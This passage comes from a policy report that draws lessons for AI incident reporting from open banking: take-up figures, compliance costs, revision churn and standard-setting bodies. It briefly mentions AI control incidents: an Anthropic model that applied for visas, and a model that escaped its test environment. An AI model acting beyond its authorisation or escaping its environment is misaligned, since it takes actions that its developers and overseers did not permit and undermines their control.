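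The content of a cyber report fits AI less well. The early warning under NIS2 must indicate whether the firm suspects an unlawful or malicious act. That makes sense when someone may have broken in, but nobody attacked Anthropic's model before it applied for visas. Hoefer explains that federal guidance from October 2026 distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source. The guidance is voluntary, and it counts an event as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

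For incident reports, aviation and cybersecurity are better models than open banking on most points. Open banking mainly helps with designing the reporting channel, including permissions for individual fields, tests against a published standard, and a record of what changed between versions. It is more useful for evaluation access, because aviation and cyber reports are written after an event and offer no model for answering an outsider's requests.

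## How many people used open banking, and why

Supporters and critics of open banking both judge it by take-up, the share of eligible people or firms that actively use an interface. They often disagree about the figure. In July 2024, Accenture's *Consumer Data Right Strategic Review* (2024) put take-up in Australia at 0.31% of bank customers. At about the same time, Basiq, a company that connects apps to bank data, described growth as "booming" in its report *Changing perspectives* (2024).

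Basiq reported that connections on its platform rose from 10,400 in October 2022 to 777,000 in March 2024. But Accenture's annual figures add up to only about 476,000 data-sharing arrangements across the banks from the 2020 launch to the end of 2023. One company's platform is unlikely to have had more connections than the whole industry, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things.

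### Five meanings of adoption

"Adoption" can refer to the number of firms connected, requests made, consents granted, active users or people who benefited. The table gives recent figures for the first four. The number of British firms comes from TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026), and the other British figures come from Open Banking Limited, partly through its *API Performance Stats*. The Australian figures come from Frollo's *The State of Open Banking 2026* (2026), which draws on the ACCC's public dashboard, and from Cyber Daily, which reports the ACCC's count of users. They include energy companies as well as banks.

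| Measure | Country | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms connected | UK | 145 authorised providers | January 2026 | TechRepublic |
| Firms connected | Australia | 39 accredited data recipients and 160 representatives | March 2025 | Australian Treasury |
| Requests made | UK | 3.13 billion successful API calls in a month | October 2026 | Open Banking Limited |
| Requests made | Australia | 4.48 billion API calls in a year | Year to June 2026 | Frollo |
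| Consents granted | Australia | 1,347,328 active authorisations | June 2026 | Frollo |
| Active users | UK | 18.81 million user connections | June 2026 | Open Banking Limited |
| Active users | Australia | More than 1.3 million people | July 2026 | Cyber Daily |

The number of firms or accounts connected to open banking is a poor guide to how many people use it. Accenture counted 145 connected firms in the UK in 2021, when the country had about 3 million users. By January 2026 the number of firms was the same, but users had passed 16 million. In Australia, almost 99.8% of consumer bank accounts were connected by mid-2024, according to Vixio's *FinTech Australia Urges Regulators To Publish Clearer Data On Open Banking* (2024), but very few customers had shared any data.

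The number of data requests, or API calls, depends heavily on how developers write their software. In June 2026, British banks received 2.81 billion calls, about 149 for each user connection, or five a day. Few people check a budgeting app that often, so much of this traffic is probably apps refreshing balances in the background. Calls rose 4.4% that month while user connections fell 4.2%. New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) also leads with requests. Its *Uptake of Consumer Data Right* (2026) gives more than 27.5 million for October 2026, which could come from many occasional users or a few apps that make frequent requests.

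Consents reflect actual use more closely, but one person can give several. Accenture found about 1.1 arrangements per active customer in Australia. At that rate, the 1.35 million authorisations of June 2026 would belong to about 1.2 million customers. The ACCC's "1.3 million Australians" may therefore be a count of authorisations.

British figures for users have a similar flaw. Open Banking Limited reported 15.16 million users for July 2025, "nearly one in three" adults, but according to a footnote it was counting connections to bank brands, so someone who uses open banking with accounts at both Barclays and Nationwide counts twice. The total also includes small businesses and people who have only made a payment. A widely quoted figure of 13.3 million active users in March 2025 comes from the same series, as do the "16 million users" in *Open banking*, a progress report from the FCA, the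 UK's financial regulator.

Benefits are the hardest to measure, and most of the evidence comes from companies that sell open banking services. Mortgage brokers save about 40 minutes per client, according to FinTech Australia's *Australian Open Banking reaches inflection point with industry-wide momentum building*. Martin (2026) reports in *Open banking hits record use as NextGen loan applications surge 234%* that one lender, Beyond Bank, processes applications 50% faster than before. Neither figure shows whether borrowers got cheaper loans, which is closer to what regulators wanted.

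### The 0.31% figure

The Australian Banking Association, whose members have to pay for the system, commissioned Accenture's review, according to FST Media's *Four years in, CDR uptake remains ‘disappointingly low’*. The association's chief executive, Anna Bligh, used the findings to urge the government to "go back to the drawing board". The review compared Australia's 0.31% with 9.8% in the EU, 12.7% in the UK, 19.6% in Brazil, 45–70% in Singapore and 61.7% in India.

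These percentages are not fully comparable. Accenture estimated that 174,000 Australian customers, or 0.31% of bank customers, were actively sharing data at the end of 2023. That implies about 56 million bank customers in a country of about 27 million people. Accenture took its totals from the banks' own publications, so a person with accounts at three banks probably counts three times. The British figure of 12.7% seems to be a share of adults, since 7 million users at that rate implies a total of 55 million, roughly the UK's adult population. As a share of Australia's 21 million or so adults, take-up would have been about 0.8%, still only about a fifteenth of the British figure.

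Accenture estimated the Singapore range from surveys of attitudes rather than use, in which 44% of people called data sharing a "must have" and 71% said they were willing to share data with brands they trusted. Accenture's 61.7% figure for India covers the "Indian Stack", which combines data sharing with a national digital identity and instant payments, so it may include people who have never shared account data.

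Accenture also found that 51% of the arrangements open at some point in 2023 had lapsed or ended by the end of the year, mainly, it said, because customers didn't find the services valuable enough to keep. Rehan D'Almeida, the chief executive of FinTech Australia, an industry association, objected to the focus on active arrangements. He told Vixio that people mainly used the system for things like loan applications, which need the data only once. He also asked the Treasury and the ACCC to publish the total numbers of users, consents and API calls.

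D'Almeida was right about the lapse rate. A borrower who shares data in March and gets a mortgage in April has no reason to keep sharing it, but Accenture's figures would count the arrangement as lapsed. Usage was still low with one-off users included. In Accenture's figures, new users in 2023 came to 0.40% of bank customers, and adding the 0.10% who were already active at the start of the year gives 0.5% at most. The Australian Treasury, which had no obvious reason to understate the figure, reports that 226,000 consumers used the system in the six months to June 2024, or about 1% of adults.

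The 0.31% figure is well out of date. Even if every authorisation in June 2026 belonged to a different adult, take-up would be only about 6%, though that is many times higher than in 2023.

### Testing the explanations

Britain started two and a half years before Australia, but that explains only part of the gap. Four years after its launch, the UK had 5 million users, or about 9% of adults, according to FF News' *Open Banking passes the 5 million users milestone* (2022). Four years after its own launch, Australia had reached about 1%. The gap then narrowed. The UK had passed 7 million users, or 13%, after five years, according to FF News' *UK reaches 7 million Open Banking users milestone*, and Australia was at about 6% after six.

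Accenture emphasises infrastructure that existed before data sharing began, such as digital identity and instant payments. Brazil is probably the best evidence for this, given the problems with the figures for India and Singapore. Its central bank introduced Pix, an instant payment system, around the same time as open banking. But Brazil also had Nubank, a large online bank that wanted to use the data. By July 2024 Nubank held 15 million consents, a third of the country's total, and used them to show customers their accounts elsewhere and warn them about overdrafts.

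Infrastructure doesn't explain why the UK was so far ahead of Australia. Accenture rated both countries as having little or no supporting infrastructure, few unmet customer needs and low trust. Australia also had an instant payment system, and by 2021 customers had registered 10 million PayIDs (phone numbers or other identifiers used to receive payments) for it.

The important difference is that British apps could use open banking to start a payment and Australian apps could not. Australia passed a legal framework for this in August 2024, but the government postponed the detailed rules. In the UK, Open Banking Limited called payments the biggest driver of adoption in 2025, and customers made 40.16 million of them in June 2026. Someone who pays a tax bill this way counts as a British "user" without sharing any transaction history. Part of the gap therefore reflects a service that Australia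 didn't offer, and is weak evidence of how willing people are to share data.

Britain followed the opposite order, with open banking growing before it was linked to digital identity. *UK adds open banking to GOV.UK One Login identity verification* (McConvey, 2026) reports the government's October 2026 announcement that people would be able to use bank-verified information to prove their identity on its One Login service. Open banking already had more than 18 million user connections by then, so this link can't have caused the earlier growth.

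Failed consents were a serious problem in Australia. FinTech Australia found that nearly 30% of attempts to authorise data sharing failed at the bank. According to Martin, about two thirds of abandoned consents at three of the largest banks ended in the first two steps, when customers identify themselves and log in. The official figures leave out some failures because, according to the CDR Support Portal, banks need not report customers who gave up before the identification stage.

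But if 70 of every 100 attempts succeed, fixing every failure would raise completed consents by only 43%. That would have lifted Australian take-up in 2023 from about 0.8% of adults to 1.1%. Failures may do more damage indirectly, by convincing companies that a service isn't worth building.

Business customers found it much harder to share their data. A business must nominate someone to do it, and where banks handle this manually, 50–60% of applicants drop out, compared with 3% for consumer loan applications through Verifier, a company that checks borrowers' incomes. A lender that loses half its business applicants has good reason to return to asking for bank statements. Some businesses couldn't share their data at all. The Commonwealth Bank paid $792,000 in penalties after the ACCC alleged that it had failed to enable sharing for certain business accounts, according to FX News Group's *CBA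 pays $792k in penalties for alleged breaches of Consumer Data Right*.

The evidence on whether data quality affected use is less clear. Around late 2023, the average Australian bank returned transactions in 1.06 seconds with 99% reliability, according to Frollo, so speed and uptime alone did not attract many users. But a fast reply can still contain wrong data. ACCC's *CDR data quality survey 2026* (2026) defines good data as accurate, complete and in the required format. Martin reports that quality improved markedly over the past year, during which use more than doubled. The government had also simplified the consent process and more lenders had adopted the system, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from better data.

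The best-supported explanation is that uptake depends on having a clear use for the data. In 2023 many of Australia's leading services were budgeting apps, and 70 of the 83 data recipients in Accenture's sample had fewer than 1,000 arrangements each. Lending has since led the growth. In September 2026, 10.1% of loans lodged through ApplyOnline, a mortgage application platform, used open banking data. Frollo published that figure, and its owner, which also runs ApplyOnline, has an interest in promoting this use. Still, the explanation makes sense, because data straight from the bank is faster for a lender to process than a statement and harder to fake.

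A clear use isn't enough to make businesses switch to open banking if a cheaper method already works. Damir Cucic, Basiq's chief executive, told Banking Day that businesses had had plenty of time to make web scraping work for them. The Treasury says online lenders found open banking data impractical to use because its privacy rules were so strict.

The Australian government accepted much of the criticism. In August 2024 it announced a "reset" of the scheme to address compliance costs and low take-up. The Australian Treasury says the reset included a simpler consent process and a focus on "high-value use cases". Consents grew almost fivefold in the two years to June 2026. The reset probably helped, although lenders' own investment may have mattered as much.

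### A user and a decision for every field

Australian banks told Accenture that policymakers had chosen which products and data to include without doing much to find out how anyone would use them. The banks had an interest in a smaller scheme, but the record supports them on this point. Use grew fastest where lenders needed particular data for a specific decision.

For AI reporting, this suggests that before lawmakers make a field compulsory, they should name someone who will use it and a decision it will help them make. For example, they could name an official at California's Office of Emergency Services who is deciding whether to call the company today. "The public, for transparency" would not be specific enough.

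The CMA mainly wanted customers to compare accounts and switch banks, but payments became the biggest driver of adoption. One objection to a strict rule on what to collect is that nobody can predict how people will use information, so such a rule might have excluded something valuable. This is a good reason to review the list of fields regularly and allow optional ones, but a weaker reason to collect everything just in case, especially in AI. Firms found new uses for open banking because many of them could experiment with the data, whereas only a few officials will see the most sensitive AI reports.

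The date of the incident, one of the four items on California's incident form, illustrates the rule. Its obvious user is an official at the Office of Emergency Services who needs to decide whether the company reported on time. But the official can't decide that from the incident date alone, because SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, which may be long after it happened.

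Suppose a model causes a reportable incident on 15 July, and the developer discovers it on 28 September and reports it on 5 October. From the incident date alone, the report looks 67 days late, even though the developer filed it within a week of discovery. The incident date field fails the test for that decision unless the form also includes the date of discovery. With both dates, the official could see that the report was on time and that the problem went unnoticed for 75 days, and could then decide whether to question the developer about its monitoring.

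## What compliance cost, and who paid

Every compulsory field costs money to supply. In open banking, a bank pays once to build the interface. It then pays to run it, including servers, support staff and routine checks, and to adapt it whenever the standard changes. Lawmakers who want a cheaper scheme need to know which of these three costs is largest, because issuing fewer revisions, for example, doesn't reduce the cost of building the interface.

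Some of the best evidence comes from Australia. Heidi Richards, an independent consultant, wrote the Australian Treasury's *Consumer Data Right Compliance Costs Review* (2023) after 26 interviews with companies and government agencies. She concluded that costs appeared to have far exceeded the official forecasts. Her remit didn't include assessing the benefits, so her review doesn't show whether the scheme was worth the money. The interviews were also confidential, so individual companies' figures are hard to check.

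### Australia's forecasts and the banks' bill

Australian officials made two main cost forecasts. In 2018 they expected open banking to cost the banking industry A$87 million a year, and in 2020 they expected the scheme's rules to cost A$106 million a year. A government review from December 2017 devoted less than four of its 158 pages to implementation and compliance costs and gave no overall estimate.

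Richards found that individual data holders had each spent from under A$1 million to well over A$100 million by late 2023, but she didn't add these up. The best-known total comes from the banks' side. In a review for the Australian Banking Association, Accenture estimated that the industry spent about A$1.5 billion from 2018 to 2023, or roughly A$243 million a year, almost three times the 2018 forecast.

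The comparison isn't fair, though. The forecasts are annual averages, which presumably include cheaper years after the building work ends, while Accenture's six years contain most of that work. The banks, which wanted a cheaper scheme, also reported their own spending, which totalled A$1.1 billion. Accenture then added about 30% to account for banks outside the survey, subsidiary brands and spending that banks could not attribute directly. About 3% of the reported spending went on things other than compliance.

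Even without Accenture's addition, the average would be about A$187 million a year, more than twice the 2018 forecast. The forecast was therefore probably much too low, but by how much is uncertain.

Accenture's yearly figures, in millions of Australian dollars, show when the banks spent the money:

| Year | Reported by major banks | Reported by mid-tier banks | Estimate for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
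| 2019 | 113 | 3 | 151 |
| 2020 | 192 | 44 | 308 |
| 2021 | 210 | 127 | 438 |
| 2022 | 173 | 56 | 298 |
| 2023 | 140 | 42 | 237 |

These figures fit Richards's range for the largest banks, since the major banks reported costs of A$847 million over the six years, or about A$212 million each. They fit less well with her finding that larger data holders' ongoing costs had fallen only marginally, if at all, because the major banks reported spending a third less in 2023 than in 2021. But the banks still spent more in 2023 than in 2019, the year before customers could share any data, so the costs continued after the interface went live.

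### Old systems and unusual products

Most data holders told Richards that their core systems could not share data in real time. Small banks often rely on platforms that process transactions in batches. Banks generally had to copy the data into a central database and add software to answer requests. For a mid-sized bank, running this could be like running a second core banking system.

Product variety added to the cost of compliance. A bank that has grown through mergers may keep its credit cards, mortgages and business accounts on separate systems, each with its own way of identifying customers. Richards found that adding products seemed to raise costs more than proportionally. The ACCC temporarily exempted some specialised products, such as reverse mortgages and margin loans. Some banks closed product lines because compliance would have cost too much. None of the cost totals include the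 loss to customers who had used those products.

The standard also covered situations that may rarely arise. For instance, banks had to supply seven years of data and make closed accounts available. But data holders contributed to the complexity too, by asking for some of the restrictions on joint accounts. When those restrictions proved impractical, parts of the system needed expensive rework.

Australia also acted before some international standards were ready, including one for the security of financial APIs. The major banks were the first to comply and had to build much of their infrastructure themselves. More ready-made software became available later, but banks generally couldn't use international products because the Australian standard had local differences. Australian suppliers had to rebuild their software to sell it abroad.

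### Twenty versions in three and a half years

Australia published 20 versions of its data standards between the start of data sharing in July 2020 and December 2023, including seven in 2023. Most data holders told Richards that these constant changes were the main cause of their ongoing costs. One bank said that "open banking can break anything", so even a small revision required tests across the whole bank.

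Most of the changes in 2023 came from participants' requests or from officials preparing for future rules, not from new legal requirements. In June 2023 the standards body proposed more than 20 changes to product and account data. One of the requests behind them, for extra credit card data, came from a company that no longer operates in Australia. Others came from a single data recipient that gave no figures to show why they mattered.

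Another revision changed what banks had to report to the ACCC about how their interfaces performed. This is the closest Australian equivalent to a change in AI reporting rules, because the information went to a regulator instead of an app. The standards body published the changes in July 2023 but mistakenly drafted the main ones as optional. It issued a corrected version in October and kept the original November deadline. The confusion was bad enough that the ACCC added the problem to its list of compliance gaps for banks to fix.

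The banks had an obvious reason to complain about revisions, and some revisions fixed real faults. Data recipients told Richards they spent a lot of time resolving problems with data quality and slow responses. Neither she nor Accenture separated the cost of adapting to revisions from other ongoing costs, so its exact share is unknown. But the complaint about revisions was unusually consistent, and some data recipients made it too.

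Companies suggested limiting the standard to two or three releases a year, with nine to twelve months' notice. Richards supported a small number of scheduled releases but acknowledged that this would delay new features. Her review and Accenture's both came before August 2024, when the government reset the scheme and the responsible minister called it a "good idea, badly executed", according to Ashurst's *Resetting Australia's Consumer Data Right*.

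### Britain's £20 million forecast

The British overrun is easier to measure because it concerns a single organisation. The CMA expected the banks to spend at most £20 million on the body that would implement open banking and the trustee in charge of it. By October 2021 the body had cost more than £150 million, according to an investigation cited by Baker. That figure doesn't include what the nine banks spent on their own systems.

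The body lasted about two and a half times as long as planned and cost about three times as much per year. The CMA had expected the work to take about two years, which implies a budget of roughly £10 million a year. Instead, the body spent £150 million over about five years, or £30 million a year.

Baker traces the error partly to the timetable. The CMA chose a January 2018 deadline to match PSD2, although some of those involved thought it unrealistic. The CMA lacked advice on how hard it is to change complex banking systems and agree technical standards among many companies. Its Order set out principles and left the technical details for later, which made the Order easier to adapt but left room for disagreement about what the project included. Officials revised the plan in November 2017, July 2018 and May 2020, as new requirements appeared and some banks needed more time. No formal review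 forced the CMA to reconsider its original estimate when the schedule slipped.

An AI law could have the same problem. If it leaves the reporting schema to a later process, as the New York act largely does, any cost estimate made when the law passes is partly a guess about what the schema will require. It would make sense to revise the estimate once a draft schema exists.

### The European Union's estimate

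Consultants for the European Commission estimated that banks spent €2.2 billion developing APIs for PSD2. They put the average at about €430,000 for a small or medium-sized bank and €14.8 million for a large one. Maintenance cost about €278 million a year, or 13% of the development cost. The Commission had assumed in 2013 that the extra cost of giving outside firms access would be limited.

The €2.2 billion is very likely an overestimate, because it doesn't separate open banking from other work on the banks' IT systems, such as security and cloud computing. It also isn't directly comparable to the Australian total, which covers running costs and a wider range of products.

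The EU let banks choose their own API designs, which moved some of the cost to data recipients. A budgeting company that wanted to serve customers of many banks had to connect to many different interfaces or pay an aggregator, a company that maintains the connections and offers them as one service. The consultants estimated that data recipients spent €140–285 million developing products that used the APIs and €53 million a year maintaining them. A common standard would have saved recipients some of this money, but banks that had already built different interfaces would have had to pay to convert them.

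### Why mid-sized banks struggled most

From 2021 to 2023, compliance cost the major Australian banks about 0.2% of their operating revenue and mid-tier banks 0.7%, according to Accenture. One mid-tier bank told Accenture that the scheme "took 90% of our digital capacity, people, and funding". Several other banks said they had delayed projects that customers wanted more.

Accenture also calculated that mid-tier banks had spent A$6,100 for each customer who had shared data by the end of 2023, compared with A$2,800 at the major banks. This is a weaker measure of the burden because it depends on take-up as much as on cost, and it would have fallen as more customers shared data even if the banks had cut no costs.

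Smaller banks complained too. The trade news site Finextra reported that Michael Lawrence, who heads the association for Australia's customer-owned banks, said smaller banks had collectively invested more than A$100 million and that the scheme had made it harder for them to compete. If so, a policy meant to increase competition hindered some competitors. But Richards found that the data holders who were least concerned about ongoing costs and reported the smoothest experience were small ones that could rely almost entirely on specialist suppliers.

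Mid-sized banks therefore probably bore the heaviest relative burden. Their systems were too complicated for a ready-made product, but they had far less money and staff than the major banks. Relying on a supplier also has drawbacks for small banks. They rarely responded to consultations on the standard, and only two main suppliers served them, so a problem at one could affect many banks.

AI developers may follow a similar pattern if suppliers start selling reporting software. A company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws would have to meet all the duties, possibly with only a small compliance team. The largest developers could spread the cost of the same work over far more revenue.

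### The American dispute over fees

Under the CFPB's 2024 rule, American banks could not charge for the access they had to provide. Banks sued within hours of the rule's release, partly over this ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield*. They argued that the rule forced them to pay for APIs and other upgrades, so aggregators such as Plaid should contribute.

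The Trump administration at first asked the court to strike down the rule. This gave JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, an opportunity to introduce fees for aggregators in July 2025. Financial technology and cryptocurrency companies complained that the fees were high enough to put some firms out of business. The CFPB then asked the court to pause the case while the agency rewrote the rule.

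JPMorgan said the 1.89 billion requests it had received from intermediaries in a single month were "massively taxing" its systems. In September 2025 it reached a deal with Plaid for fees of a fraction of a cent per request, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*. The exact price is not public, but 1.89 billion requests a month would cost about $1.9 million at a tenth of a cent each and about $9.5 million at half a cent. Plaid said it would not pass the fees on to its 7,000 clients.

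JPMorgan later made deals with other aggregators and accepted a lower fee than it had first proposed, according to The Star's *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025). The bank said this showed that "the free market worked". In letters to the CFPB, banks and fintech companies both cited JPMorgan's fees as a preview of what would happen if the bureau allowed banks to charge for access, but they drew opposite conclusions, as Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025) reports. Supporters of fees argued that they let the market set the price of access and help pay for maintenance.

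The banks have a good argument for charging apps to cover running costs. If requests are free, an app has little reason to limit how often it refreshes a customer's balance, and the bank has to pay for the servers. The argument is weaker for building costs and change overhead, which hardly depend on the number of requests. Banks in the EU have also said that free access gives them no incentive to offer a better API.

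The main argument against fees is that banks have the power to use them against competitors. A bank is the only direct source of its customers' account data, and it competes with many of the firms that want that data. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a bank had set its price to cover its costs or to keep a rival out. JPMorgan's lower final fee suggests that large aggregators can bargain, but it is weak evidence of how a small company would do on its own.

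In August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposed new rule to the White House for review. It had been considering a compromise in which banks would answer a certain number of data requests for free and could charge for the rest, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. Under such a rule, a lender that checks an applicant's account once might never pay, while a budgeting app that refreshes several times a day might have to. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reported that experts expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the details.

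This dispute has no close equivalent in AI incident reporting. A data recipient can pay for access because it earns money from the data, but the state office that receives an incident report doesn't sell anything. Developers pay to produce their own reports, and in New York large developers also share the cost of running the scheme. Fees are more likely to become an issue for outside evaluators, whose tests can use a lot of a developer's computing power.

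### A hypothetical AI developer's yearly cost

The following example shows how revisions and jurisdictions could affect an AI developer's costs. All the dollar amounts in it are invented.

Suppose a developer reports to four authorities, in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and each has its own schema. For each authority, the developer spends $200,000 a year on collecting, checking and filing information. Whenever an authority releases a new version of its schema, the developer spends $40,000 on assessing it and testing the whole reporting system, however small the release. Each individual change in the schema costs another $10,000 to build. The yearly cost is then:

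**number of authorities × ($200,000 + releases × $40,000 + changes × $10,000)**

If each authority makes 14 changes a year across seven releases, as Australia did in 2023, the changes cost the developer $620,000 a year per authority. This excludes the cost of building the original system.

| Each authority's yearly revisions | One authority | Four authorities | Ten authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
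| 7 releases, 14 changes | $620,000 | $2.48 million | $6.2 million |
| 2 releases, 14 changes | $420,000 | $1.68 million | $4.2 million |
| 2 releases, 7 changes | $350,000 | $1.4 million | $3.5 million |

With four authorities, combining the same changes into two releases saves $800,000 a year, about a third of the total, all from fewer rounds of assessment and testing. Dropping half the changes saves another $280,000. The number of authorities has the largest effect because it multiplies every cost, including the running cost, so the developer would save most if several authorities accepted one filing.

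The example probably overstates the cost of dealing with three American states, since their laws share most of their definitions and a lawyer could assess many changes for all three at once. Coding agents could also make changes cheaper to build. But $10,000 could be far too low for a field that requires information the developer doesn't record. A field for the date of discovery is easy to add if the company already logs that date, but may require a new monitoring process if it doesn't. Richards noticed that small changes in wording could be very expensive in banking too.

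For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the highest figure for four authorities, $2.48 million, is about 0.5% of revenue, which is between the shares that major and mid-tier Australian banks paid. For a developer with $10 billion, it is about 0.02%, so it would be hard to argue that the company can't afford to report. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay over 12% if it had to do all this work, although the state laws exempt smaller companies from many of the duties.

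For the largest developers, staff time is likely to be a bigger constraint than money. The engineers who can explain why a model escaped its test environment are probably the same people who need to stop it from happening again. If an authority changes its reporting form during an investigation, they may lose a few days to the change, which is a good reason to announce the release dates of new versions well in advance.

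## Four ways of setting a technical standard

In open banking, a standard-setter writes and maintains the schemas and technical rules, and decides when they change and what goes into each new version. The UK, Australia, the EU and the US each chose a different kind of standard-setter, and they also divided funding, approval and enforcement differently.

| Task | UK | Australia | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
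| Writes the standard | Open Banking Limited, a company set up by nine banks | Data Standards Body, part of the Treasury | Industry groups, or a bank on its own | Financial Data Exchange, an industry non-profit |
| Pays for it | The nine banks | The government | The groups' members and individual banks | The organisation's members |
| Approves it | A trustee, subject to the CMA | The Data Standards Body's chair | Nobody approves the specifications; the European Commission adopts general requirements | The organisation itself, once the CFPB has recognised it |
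| Monitors banks | The trustee and the CMA | The ACCC | National authorities | The CFPB |
| Enforces | The CMA | The ACCC and the privacy regulator | National authorities | The CFPB, until a court stopped it |

All four models had failures. Some came from the design, so competent people following the same rules would probably have had the same trouble. Others came from execution, where someone had the power to prevent the problem and didn't use it. Anyone copying one of these models needs to know which failures came from the design, because hiring better people won't fix them.

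### Britain's trustee

The CMA's Order made the nine banks set up and fund Open Banking Limited and appoint an Implementation Trustee approved by the CMA. The trustee proposed the timetable and had the final say on the standards, subject to the CMA. Banks and other interested parties could argue their case in a steering group, but the group could not make decisions. The CMA designed it this way so that the project could move quickly.

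This worked technically. Baker partly credits the Order's lack of technical detail, since nobody could have supplied that detail in early 2017. Some of the risks raised at the start, such as customer data breaches, never materialised. By May 2022, more than 300 service providers had enrolled in the company's directory.

The company itself was in much worse shape. In September 2020, after a whistle-blower complained, Alison White, a non-executive director with no previous involvement in banking, began an independent investigation. A law firm interviewed 49 people for her. White's *Investigation of Open Banking Limited* (2021) concluded that the trustee had not ensured that the company was properly managed. Twenty-eight witnesses had made complaints, some about bullying and harassment. When the company investigated complaints at all, it rarely interviewed the complainant, and in one case somebody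 destroyed the evidence afterwards. The investigators found no corruption, and they thought that the trustee and his programme director had delivered open banking effectively.

Part of the trouble was that the trustee had two jobs. He chaired the company that wrote the standards, and he monitored whether the nine banks, which paid for the company, were complying with the Order. If a bank missed a deadline and blamed a late change to the standard, the trustee would have had to judge whether his own company had caused the delay. He also had a director's duties under company law, which could conflict with his duties under the Order.

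Hardly anyone could challenge the trustee. For most of his tenure, he and the finance director were the only board members, and after the finance director resigned he was the only one. The programme director, who ran the daily work, was not on the board. The company had around 200 staff at one point, and for most of its existence it relied entirely on contractors. Until mid-2019 the finance director also ran human resources.

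The banks funded the company but had no clear right to approve its budget or even to see detailed accounts. The Order required them to use their "best endeavours" to make sure the company followed its governance arrangements, but gave them no obvious way to do so. White wrote that governance "fell down the cracks between the CMA and the CMA9" (the nine banks).

### The two-year assumption

Most of these choices look less strange given that everyone expected the company to close after about two years. A short project can manage with contractors, a tiny board and a short rulebook. The CMA expected a small organisation with a narrow focus, and the CMA's own staff were busy finishing the Order at the time.

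The CMA had no formal review points to make it revisit the assumption, so it could extend the timetable three times without asking whether the company still had the right structure. Baker thinks the July 2018 extension should have prompted that question, because by then the project was clearly going to be bigger and take longer. The CMA had between three and six people overseeing the project, all with other work. The CMA's board paid little attention until summer 2020.

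One episode makes it hard to put all the blame on the trustee. In late 2019 he recommended improving the company's governance and adding a non-executive director to the board. The CMA's staff decided to leave this for a later discussion about the long-term future of open banking. They didn't pass the recommendation on to the CMA's executives, and no one acted on it.

The trustee's two jobs, the banks' unclear rights and the missing review points were faults in the arrangement. The mishandled complaints were failures of execution, as were the company's 2018 accounts, which it filed 70 days late. The board of two was partly a fault in the arrangement, which allowed it, and partly a failure of execution, because the CMA could have changed the governance rules at any time, provided it first consulted the banks and the trustee. The trustee resigned in October 2021, when the CMA also promised new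 non-executive directors in its *Update on Open Banking*. The following year the CMA rewrote the rules on the company's composition, budget and funding, as its *Updated governance arrangements for Open Banking* records.

Getting the technology built does not seem to have required concentrated power, or at least this history doesn't prove that it did. A trustee can make the final decision in a technical dispute and still answer to independent directors about staff complaints, contracts and late accounts. The CMA's staff followed the technical work closely and issued directions when banks fell behind, but nobody monitored the company as closely.

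### Australia's government standard-setter

Australia gave the job of setting standards to officials, which avoided Britain's problem of having a private company do public work. The Data Standards Body is part of the Treasury, and its chair makes the standards as the scheme's legal rules direct. The chair must first consult the ACCC, the privacy regulator and a dedicated advisory committee.

Industry had a large part in the early work, with companies joining technical working groups between 2018 and 2020 to draft the first standards. Later, according to Heidi Richards's review for the Australian Treasury, the standards body's own staff seem to have done more of the work. They dealt with a backlog of issues raised by participants, as well as changes required by new policies. Anyone could propose a change, which made the process open but also meant that changes kept coming.

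The process lacked a published explanation of why a given change was worth making. Richards found little analysis of how the decision-makers had weighed the costs to banks against the benefits to data recipients and customers. The chair may well have weighed them privately, but a bank that had warned of a large cost couldn't tell whether the decision-makers had considered its warning and disagreed or had not read it.

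Several of her suggestions address this. Consultations could ask companies to put numbers on costs and benefits, and the government could add both to the things the chair has to consider. Officials could publish a summary of the responses, and how they had used them, with the decision. She also thought the advisory committee could do more if it had an independent chair, a more representative membership and a written record of its advice. Companies could test a draft before it became final, though that would slow the process.

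Beyond these repairs, Richards sketched two alternative models, which she offered only as starting points.

In her regulator-led model, officials would bundle changes to each industry's rules and standards into a few packages a year, each with a formal analysis of its likely effects. One or two regulators might take over the work that several agencies now share. Fewer, longer consultations would suit consumer groups and small banks, which can't spare someone to follow a technical discussion every week. In October 2023, six major consultations were open at once.

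Richards's industry-led model would hand the standards to an industry body, perhaps an enlarged version of the advisory committee. Legislation would still set basic requirements, and a regulator would keep the power to decide certain key questions. Richards saw a reasonable argument for this model because the scheme had needed heavy government direction to start but might not always need it. Other open standards and the big payment systems work in a similar way.

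The industry-led model would probably produce standards that are cheaper to implement, because the people who have to build them would help write them. But many Australian banks saw open banking mainly as a cost, and a body in which they had most of the votes might save money by leaving out data that their competitors wanted. The regulator-led model reduces that risk, but a data recipient with an urgent fault might wait months for the next package. A duty to publish the reasoning would help under either model and wouldn't require a new institution.

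The weak reasoning was mostly a failure of the arrangement. Richards's proposal to amend the chair's objectives implies that those objectives did not include costs and benefits, and a body that takes its work from a list of requests will tend to keep making changes. But nothing stopped officials from publishing better explanations, so poor execution was partly to blame. The division of responsibility among several agencies is purely a matter of design. The legal position was also odd, because the ACCC and the privacy regulator could enforce the rules directly, while the law treated the technical standards as private contracts between participants, although companies regarded the standards as binding.

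### Several European standards

The EU wrote requirements and left the specifications to the market. PSD2 required the European Banking Authority (EBA), the agency that coordinates bank supervision across the EU, to draft technical requirements for access to accounts. The Commission adopted them as Delegated Regulation 2018/389, and they took effect in September 2019, twenty months after the deadline for applying PSD2.

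The regulation specifies what an interface must achieve. A bank has to document its interface, offer a way to test it, and normally give three months' notice before changing it. A dedicated interface must be as available and as fast as the bank's own online service for customers. The regulation doesn't prescribe field names or the layout of a transaction record, so two banks could comply and still send data about the same payment in different formats.

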